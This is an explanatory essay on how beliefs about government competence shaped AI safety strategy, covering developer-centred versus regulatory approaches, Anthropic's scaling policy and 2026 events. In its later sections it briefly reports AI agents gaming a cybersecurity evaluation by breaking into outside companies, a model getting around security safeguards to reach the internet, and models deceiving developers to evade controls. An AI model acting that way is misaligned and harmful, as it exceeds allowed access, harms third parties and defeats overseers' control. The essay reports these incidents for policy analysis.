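# Beliefs about state competence and how they shaped AI safety governance strategy

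## What state competence means and why AI strategy depends on it

State competence is how well a government does a given task, such as noticing a danger, judging a technology, enforcing a rule or running a project. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have argued about it for over a decade because it affects where they should put their effort. If governments are likely to fail, these people may be most useful inside the companies that build AI, where a few people can still change how a system turns out. Drafting laws, campaigning for them or working at the agency that will enforce them makes more sense if governments are likely to cope.

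The technologies at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the more advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. One fear is loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes this in its summary of the 2026 international safety report as a hypothesized situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining it could be very costly. Another fear is that new AI weapons will make war between states more likely. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) lists this among the catastrophic risks.

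For many researchers the question is about their own careers. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours has published *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to the government bodies and other institutions where a newcomer might do the most good. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) answered that "it's complicated" and depends on the role, the company and the person. In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was blunter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to quit, but also doubted that enough regulation would come in time. He pointed them towards non-profit work such as LawZero, a laboratory he founded and that the governments of Canada and Germany had just agreed to fund. Days later, Bengio still asked governments for a new regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio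 join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. These positions are compatible, because someone can doubt that governments will act and still believe that they could.

### Ability, willingness and trustworthiness

"Governments can't handle AI" may mean at least three things: that they are unable to, that they are unwilling to, or that they can't be trusted with the power to. A government that wants to stop street crime but has too few trained officers is willing but unable. One that has plenty of officers but keeps them on other work is able but unwilling. Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) points out that a police state may well succeed in controlling crime through mass arrests and torture. Such a government is both able and willing, but few people would trust it with more power. Fukuyama notes that most believers in liberal democracy would accept more crime in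 exchange for legal protections.

National governments show the same gaps. During the two World Wars, the United States showed it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime. Fukuyama attributes the lower peacetime rate to Americans' views on the right size of government rather than to limits on what their government can do. Imperial Germany and Japan had the opposite problem. Their very high-quality militaries took over foreign policy from the political authorities before the World Wars. Their competence made the danger worse, which is why the Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* allows that a state may have too much capacity.

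State capacity is narrower than competence. It covers the staff, money, knowledge and legal powers that make competent action possible. In *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, Savoia and Sen define it similarly, following the economists Besley and Persson, as the institutional capability to carry out policies that deliver benefits and services to households and firms. A government can have capacity and waste it. Fukuyama gives the example of Amtrak, the state-owned American railway, which might run at a profit if Congress did not also require it to serve thinly used rural routes. Experts work badly under contradictory orders, or under rules so detailed that they can't use their judgement.

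An unable government needs experts and budgets, an unwilling one needs political pressure, and an untrustworthy one needs courts, legislatures and elections that can restrain it. Sending more experts to an untrustworthy government could do harm. Perry and Uuk, drawing on research into how policies succeed, say that a policy needs both "local capacity and will". They say capacity is easier to change, because a government can find money and hire consultants.

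In practice, willingness and capacity are hard to separate. Legislators who expect an agency to botch a rule have less reason to pass it, so a reputation for incompetence weakens willingness. And a government that badly wants something can often build the capacity for it, as the wartime taxes show, though it may not do so fast enough.

### Five tasks

Ability also needs breaking up. AI could ask at least five different things of a state.

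A state must first notice a danger. Perry and Uuk describe how single dramatic events push an issue onto the public agenda. Their example is the victory of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, over the champion Lee Sedol, which set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Noticing a danger in this way takes little expertise, because a parliament can be alarmed by an event without knowing what caused it.

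Understanding the technology is harder. Officials would have to judge what a model can do and whether to trust its developer's assurances. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that governments not involved in developing a technology lose track of where it is going, and cites a count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. Chandar and Frazier (2026) complain in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that companies also hire away the people who could explain the technology to everyone else. But the companies' own understanding is limited too. Kim points out that they scale up their models, watch what emerges and adjust, so a government that could see all their work would still face considerable uncertainty.

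Making and enforcing rules is a separate task, and it may require less technical expertise than one would think. Kim's model is the regulation of genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without trying to outdo the biotechnology firms in the laboratory. The comparison is weakened by a difference in timing. Regulators could stop a crop before it reached the fields, while some of the feared AI accidents could happen inside the developer's computers, before there is any product to approve. Kim grants that AI presents "harder conditions".

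The remaining tasks matter most if the state builds advanced AI itself. It would have to run a large technical project, which means recruiting scarce engineers, buying computing power and abandoning approaches that don't work. It would also have to keep secrets, above all the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and could be copied by a thief. Secrecy can make it harder for the state to earn public trust, because most citizens can't see what it hides from foreign spies.

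A state can do one of these well and another badly. Brazil has what observers call "islands of excellence", strong agencies inside a much weaker state. Fukuyama reports that one group of scholars measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately because a national average would have missed these islands. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found similar unevenness in AI governance. It assessed countries on six dimensions and found the most progress in setting up institutions, while technical evaluation and checking whether companies comply were weaker. That is roughly what one would expect if founding an office is easier than staffing it with people who can test a model. Because competence varies within a state, a country's general reputation is a poor guide to how it would handle AI.

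Fukuyama also advises against measuring a government by its outcomes, because outcomes depend on the society around it. Two equally good regulators will get different results if one faces a better-organized industry. When a government fails to restrain AI companies, the companies themselves may be part of the reason.

### Four strategies

People in this debate have drawn four broad conclusions.

- Some follow a developer-centred strategy, which means trying to reduce AI risk mainly by influencing, joining or founding the companies that build frontier AI.
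- Some want governments to regulate those companies, with rules that could go as far as licensing, under which nobody may train or release certain models without official permission.
- Some would keep the state out as far as possible and rely on private bodies to oversee the developers.
- Some would put the state in charge, through a government project or through nationalization, which means government ownership or direct control of the companies or of their most advanced work.

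Several of these ideas are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Perry and Uuk's survey of early proposals includes Bill Joy's 2000 call for a complete moratorium on AGI research and John McGinnis's 2010 argument that the United States should steeply accelerate research on friendly AGI. People can also combine strategies, for example by working at an AI company and voting for its regulation.

The strategies require different things of the state. Regulation requires a government that can notice, understand and enforce. A state-run project requires all five abilities and a great deal of trust, because the state would be building the system under laws it writes itself. The developer-centred strategy requires the least of governments and the most of companies, so a low opinion of the state supports it only if the companies deserve a higher opinion.

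### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the dependence clearer. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a plan succeeds only if a government notices the danger (probability 0.7), decides to act (0.6), understands the technology well enough to pick a sensible measure (0.5) and carries the measure out (0.5). If the steps are independent, the chance that all four go well is their product:

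0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105, or about 0.11

A rival plan relies on the developers. It succeeds only if each of four leading companies holds back from building something dangerous, with a probability of 0.6 each:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296, or about 0.13

The developer-centred plan comes out slightly ahead. Now suppose that someone thinks better of government expertise and puts "understands" at 0.7:

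0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.147, or about 0.15

The ranking has reversed, and nothing about the companies has changed.

Both plans in this example are poor, so the choice depends on how governments compare with the alternative. Someone who stopped after the first sum would correctly conclude that governments will probably fail, but might then turn to the companies without asking how likely they are to fail. A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does compare the two. The commenter trusts the US government to put up roadblocks but doubts that it can do so without also slowing safety research, and, having looked at how the government and Anthropic each behave, does not wish that the government had more control. The case for private oversight also rests on a comparison. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes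 that any overseer, public or private, will struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, but argues that competing private bodies will struggle less than a government monopoly.

The example also shows that small changes in the estimates can change which plan looks better. The plans tie when "understands" reaches about 0.62. An even smaller change is enough if it lowers confidence in the companies, because their figure enters the calculation four times. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.57 for each company makes the plans tie. Willingness matters too, since a campaign that raised "decides" from 0.6 to 0.75 would put the government plan narrowly ahead with no gain in expertise.

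Nobody can measure these probabilities, so most people estimate them from a prior, a belief held before looking at the evidence on the specific case. Here the prior is their view of how governments usually perform. Two sensible people could easily put "understands" at 0.5 and 0.7 based only on their general impressions of public agencies, and would then recommend opposite careers to the same graduate.

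These calculations leave out trustworthiness. They estimate how often a plan works, but don't account for the possibility that a government gains control over AI and then abuses it. A reader who takes that possibility seriously would have to rate the government plan lower, and would also have to consider whether four powerful companies might abuse their power.

### Why the sums mislead

The steps are not fully independent, and this matters more than the exact figures. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky met this problem decades ago in *Implementation*, a book about federal programmes in Oakland. They multiplied the chances of getting past each official who had to approve something. According to a review reproduced on Contemporary Thinkers' page about the book, they found that the odds of success fall sharply as approvals pile up, even under nearly ideal conditions,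 so it is surprising that any programme succeeds. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that the "proof" came from its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special kind of case. Officials who meet a refusal can try again, or bundle several approvals into one bargain.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a more recent example. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. A 50 percent chance at each of the last two would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but his chance in prediction markets was 75 percent. Each stage he passed was evidence that the original picture of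 the race was wrong, so the later stages deserved higher odds than Silver first gave them.

The same correction applies to the government plan. A government that has noticed the danger and decided to act has probably been listening to people who understand it. If that raises each of the last two steps to 0.7, the total rises from about 0.11 to about 0.21. But dependence can also lower the total. A government might decide in a panic after a warning shot (a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe). If haste lowers "understands" to 0.3, the total falls to about 0.06.

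The company plan's chance of success varies more widely. If one company's restraint reassures its rivals, so that each of the other three holds back with probability 0.8, the total is about 0.31. If the rivals see an opening and each holds back with probability only 0.4, it is about 0.04. Without knowing how the steps are linked, we can say only that the government plan's chance lies between zero and 0.5, the probability of its weakest step, and the company plan's between zero and 0.6. Those ranges overlap almost entirely, so a general opinion of governments or companies cannot settle which plan is more likely to work. It would help more to know what a government tends to do once alarmed, and what the other companies do when one slows down.

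## The case for relying on AI developers because governments will fail

Fear of what rivals would do if one company slowed down shaped the AI safety movement early on. In a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to explain why people who thought AI could end the world weren't trying harder to stop it. He compared AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental activists formed one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable, also had two of the biggest safety teams.

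People worried about AI had also founded the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis in 2007 on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to make sure AI didn't destroy the world. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to start Anthropic, which they billed as even more careful. Anthropic raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists, whose overlapping movements had worried about AI for years.

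Scott Alexander thought that turning against AI companies would backfire. Shaming them would most hurt the companies capable of shame, and companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He used made-up dates to illustrate the choice, asking whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The AI safety movement also benefited from its existing alliance with the companies. They paid for safety research and gave safety researchers access to their latest models, and most AI researchers, who might one day switch to safety work, didn't yet see the movement as an enemy.

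Little of this argument depends on governments being incompetent. Scott Alexander pointed out that regulation had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in the EU and nuclear power in the United States, so even a clumsy government can hold back an industry. He would even have accepted regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, if it left three big companies researching AGI slowly and carefully. His main worry was that American rules don't apply in China.

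### Soares's practice run

In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a much more direct argument from government failure. It appeared in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, which he wrote as So8res (2022).

In early 2021, Soares had urged effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments act sanely on biological risk. Covid had just given governments an enormous warning, and he saw their response as a practice run for AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Soares thought banning it should have been far easier than restraining AI, because governments often fund the laboratories themselves and only a handful of researchers wanted to do the work. AI companies, by contrast,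 have huge sums of money behind them, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. But no global ban followed. Soares concluded that if governments couldn't ban gain-of-function research even after a pandemic, a warning shot from AI wouldn't get them to restrain AI.

He considered two counterarguments. One was that AI might need only small, imprecise interventions from governments. Soares said he didn't really understand this view, but several commenters tried to explain it. One argued that because a few countries control crucial steps in making advanced chips, a few governments could shape what happens with AI everywhere, at least for a time. Another noted that the US government was already funding AI research and imposing sanctions on China, so some policies would only require it to do more of the same. But familiar policies may be the wrong ones, since a government that spends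 heavily to beat China could make the race worse.

The other reason to expect better of governments was that they would listen once effective altruists had become senior advisers. Soares had some sympathy for this argument, but he asked why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

### Replies to Soares

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher worried about AI, replied that a government can fail at one task and succeed at an objectively harder one. He wrote that Covid was just one example, and that there might still be about a 10 percent chance of a sane response to AGI. He asked for the best historical cases of governments handling a similar problem well.

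The commenters under Soares's post suggested as examples the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is very encouraging. One commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg that found things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, and chemical weapons had turned out to be of little use in modern war. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is a better example, because many states had strong reasons to want them. It supports Kokotajlo's point, since it was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would have been. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they could put pressure on their allies. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also makes money for its developers.

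Others doubted that Covid had tested governments in the way Soares thought, because officials who believed that the virus had jumped naturally from animals had received no warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine research, which would help against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that learning from an AI warning shot would probably take a bigger leap of imagination, because the system that caused it would be much less capable than the ones people fear most.

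A reader in the UK had the opposite experience to Soares. During the pandemic, the reader wrote a paper for the government on managing risks and found officials willing to learn and to commit to doing better. Hardly anyone else seemed to be trying. The reader asked what the "valiant effort" Soares mentioned had consisted of. This may be the most damaging question anyone put to him, because the practice run is evidence about governments only if people made a serious attempt to influence them. Still, a commitment to manage risks better is much easier to get than a global ban, and the reader acknowledged that the success might have been luck, or that Britain might be easier to influence than the United States.

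Critics also accused Soares of assuming that governments were rational and then despairing when they weren't. They cited the Y2K bug and the tracking of dangerous asteroids as problems governments had handled well. A defender replied that Soares wasn't asking for perfection. In his view, AGI is harder than any problem governments have solved, including those two, so relying on them would require some sign that advocates could get at least one government to perform better than any in history. Covid was probably the best chance to find such a sign.

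The defender added that Soares thinks the best companies are much closer to the necessary standard than the best governments are. That is a separate claim, and the response to Covid is not evidence for it. A problem harder than any that governments have solved might also be harder than any that companies have solved.

### Warnings to companies

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Hubinger wasn't sure warning shots would ever come, but hoped that if they did, they would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah thought a warning shot would make it clear that the risk was real. He expected that more people would then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and that companies would be more willing to adopt particular safety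 techniques.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put rough numbers on the value of warning shots. He assumed that AI would end in disaster without them, and estimated the chance that they would lead to a good outcome instead:

- 0.75 that at least one warning shot happens
- 0.5 that people worried about AI have a good plan for responding to it
- 0.35 that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
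- 0.05 that the plan is enough to turn disaster into a flourishing future

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent

Lifland considered this "pretty high" for a single way of reducing AI risk. Judging by the factors, a better government might not help much. If everyone in power did exactly what the planners asked, the 0.35 would become 1, but the total would still be only about 1.9 percent. The total stays low mainly because of the 0.05, which reflects how hard Lifland thought the problem was, whoever was in charge.

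Thomas Larsen was more hopeful, because he expected AI researchers to be easier to persuade than governments. He put the chance of a warning shot at under 10 percent, the chance that it would shift resources towards safety at about 80 percent, and the chance that the shift would be enough at about 70 percent. Multiplied together, these come to less than 6 percent. The two totals aren't quite comparable, since Larsen didn't assume that disaster was otherwise certain. Another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against the 80 percent. Larsen had counted about 30 people working on alignment at OpenAI, and habryka didn't believe that anywhere near that many were working to stop AI from killing everyone.

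### What the companies promised

People who pursued the developer-centred strategy joined the companies' safety teams and tried to persuade colleagues from inside. They also experimented with how companies are run. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The strategy relied most on companies voluntarily committing to test their models and hold back dangerous ones.

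*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked experts in spring 2023 what those commitments should be. Of the 92 people contacted at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices. About 98 percent of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. Company employees were the most supportive group, with an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics.

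Support was weaker for practices that would have hindered competition. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability scored 0.6, and notifying other AI companies scored 0.4. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement for all the practices. This seems likely, because it is easy to support an audit before anyone has decided what happens when a model fails it. They hoped that companies would adopt the practices voluntarily, but also expected the best ones to be adopted into industry standards and then into law.

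Anthropic had a theory of how one company's promises could influence the others, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

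In September 2023, Anthropic made its central promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy. It also expected the most dangerous models to need safeguards that no company could provide alone, and it relied on governments to help with those by the time they were necessary.

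### The end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the unilateral promise to pause. It also published an assessment of the old policy, which described some encouraging results (Anthropic, 2026). The company had introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. California, New York and the EU had since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks, so voluntary promises helped shape the law.

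But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The same tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments hadn't helped either. Anthropic complained that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction" at the federal level, and said it would probably need help from national security agencies to protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

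Competition was another reason. Semafor reported that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

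Soares was right that governments would be slow, at least in Washington, but their inaction also made the companies less reliable. Anthropic gave up its pledge partly because governments and competitors hadn't acted. According to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did introduce the promised safeguards against biological weapons, even though it abandoned its promise to stop.

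### The warnings of 2026

In summer 2026, an incident at OpenAI tested Hubinger and Shah's idea. A swarm of AI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

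So a warning shot did affect companies' behavior, though it was less clear how much. Anthropic also changed its pace for a time, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed a predictable, verifiable slowdown across the whole industry, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

Many insiders had concluded that companies couldn't slow AI down alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. They argued that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Amodei came to a similar view, though he remained pessimistic about the speed of politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking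 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he was proposing limits on the pace of AI that would need government support, partly because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.

In October, Bengio appealed to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, drawing on his own experience. For years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and had assumed that someone else would fix any problems in time. A safety researcher at an AI company could easily make the same mistake, and the developer-centred strategy depends on such people noticing when their employer no longer deserves their help. But if they all left, the companies would lose the people most likely to take a warning shot seriously.

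The distrust became very public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Soares signed it, and MIRI had by then changed its own strategy. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos and a leading voice for building AI faster, also signed (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The breadth of this coalition shows how widely people distrusted Anthropic's claims about itself. It doesn't show whether the signatories would have trusted a government more, and they would surely have disagreed about that.

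### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

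These were real disadvantages for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether this was a real pause or Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that faking a pause would be very risky because an employee would probably expose it.

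The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the measures' effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. If the company kept up the 14-day wait as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

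Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't an independent check. A 37-day delay is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). These proposals were for the industry and didn't commit OpenAI to matching Anthropic's delay.

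Amodei himself now wants the government to be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government that power, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

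## The case that governments can act and must regulate

For most of the AI safety movement's history, few of its members seriously considered asking governments to slow AI down. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, criticized this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). By her account, people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, because they thought the task was important and that they were very smart. When it turned out to be hard, they still wouldn't try to stop others from building dangerous AI, because coordinating so many people sounded delusional to them. Grace thought they should be as ambitious about coordination as they had been about design.

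In late 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote that he expected governments to regulate AI substantially even without a push from the movement, and that he worried more about whether the rules would be any good. He and Grace were both more hopeful about governments than Soares, but Grace thought people should try to bring about a slowdown, while Barnett thought governments hardly needed persuading to act.

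### Technologies that people chose to slow

Grace's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and then agreed to prohibit certain experiments. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering.

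Some of this caution was probably excessive, as Grace acknowledges. The vaccine ban may have led to many deaths, but it still supports her point that societies often hold back useful technologies, wisely or not.

Grace's best example is human genetic modification, which could make a country more competitive but which hardly any country pursues. She knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid it. When someone in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. AI is a harder case because a better model can make money within weeks, while a genetically modified child takes decades to grow up.

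Grace also argues that the economic forces behind new technologies are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The penicillin example is weak evidence about AI today, which companies are spending enormous sums to advance.

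Grace points out that most coordination is much more ordinary than the kind critics of slowing AI tend to picture, a treaty that every country must sign and every country is tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because it isn't in their interest. People who think Victorian clothes are prettier than modern ones still don't wear them in the street, because it would look weird. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, spreading good information might be enough to deter many of them, and governments in different countries would have similar reasons to restrict it. But the comparison with sand only works if the danger is both great and obvious, and plenty of well-informed people doubt that it is.

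### Would rivals carry on?

The most serious objection to Grace's view is that whoever slows down will lose to someone less careful. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

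Grace replies that even a year's delay could be valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 as Covid spread. She also doubts that the delay would be so short, because regulation and public distaste have often slowed technologies by much more than a year or two.

Her other reply is that AI may not be an arms race at all. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In an ordinary arms race, building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, which costs both players 10. She works through the case where that chance is 50 percent, but the same payoffs can be written for any probability *p*:

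- If the rival holds back, building is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*, and holding back is worth 0.
- If the rival builds, building is worth −(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = −1 − 10*p*, and holding back is worth −10.

Whatever the rival does, each player does better by building if the probability is below 0.45 and by holding back if it is above 0.9. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so two players who could see each other holding back would both have good reason to keep holding back.

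But the players may disagree about *p*. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and with these payoffs, anyone who believed that would build AI. Grace made up the payoffs, though, and she notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. A bigger loss would make holding back attractive at a much lower probability.

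She also describes a more detailed model in which unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival is racing as fast as possible. Each player's safety work helps the other half as much as it helps itself. Even under these assumptions, the first player does best by putting all its effort into safety, since making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research, and a government could not assume that it would.

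Another common objection is that regulators don't understand AI. Grace thinks this hardly matters if the aim is to slow down a broad area of work, because ignorant regulators do that every day, usually by accident. Obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it run well. Of all the arguments for regulation, this one requires the least state competence, but it doesn't apply when a government wants to stop dangerous research and keep safety research going.

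### Regulation by default

Barnett was writing soon after President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, held in the UK. He thought that many stories about AI catastrophe assumed what he called an inattentive humanity. In the older stories, a small team in a basement builds an AI that improves itself within weeks or even hours, so governments have no time to respond. Barnett instead expected AI to spread through the economy over years, with many visible failures. People would notice the dangers and consult experts, and the rules would become stricter as the systems became more powerful.

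He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Examples of such requirements included testing a model in a simulation and using a second model as a lie detector.

Barnett wasn't confident that the rules would be well designed. His cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong bipartisan support. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who didn't intend to infringe copyright, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research around the world.

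The two arguments lead to different work. Someone who agreed with Grace might organize worried researchers, campaign in public or lobby for limits on computing power, while someone who agreed with Barnett would do better to design tests for dangerous models or advise the people drafting the rules. Barnett was wary of broad public campaigns because hurried legislators might pass crude rules. Grace was much less afraid of crude rules, since they would probably still slow AI down.

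One objection to Barnett is that politicians can talk about a danger for years without doing much, and the record since 2023 partly supports it. That year OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's governor later vetoed S.B. 1047, an ambitious safety bill that included a way to shut models down completely. In 2025 California and New York passed lighter laws that mainly require developers to publish their safety plans. Legislators in both states considered making companies hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea, though Illinois has since adopted it. CSIS found that the heaviest proposals had failed and that the successful ones mirrored what the industry was already doing.

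Barnett's defenders could answer that he expected regulation to become stricter as models became more capable, and that this has begun to happen. The Trump administration came to office promising to remove "red tape". In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House started to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. An executive order in June made these reviews voluntary. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to report any model that seriously increased the risk of catastrophe by deceiving them to get around their controls.

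That somewhat supports Barnett's prediction that governments would pay attention, but gives much less support to his claim that adequate rules would come by default. A duty to report deception is weaker than a duty to test for it, and the bill hasn't passed. A forecast for 2035 might also be too late to help. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, according to Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

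### What companies can't do

People can argue for regulation without believing that governments are especially competent, on the grounds that only governments have some of the necessary powers. OpenAI itself makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. It says decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one company. It expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up AI research, making it even harder for a cautious company to wait.

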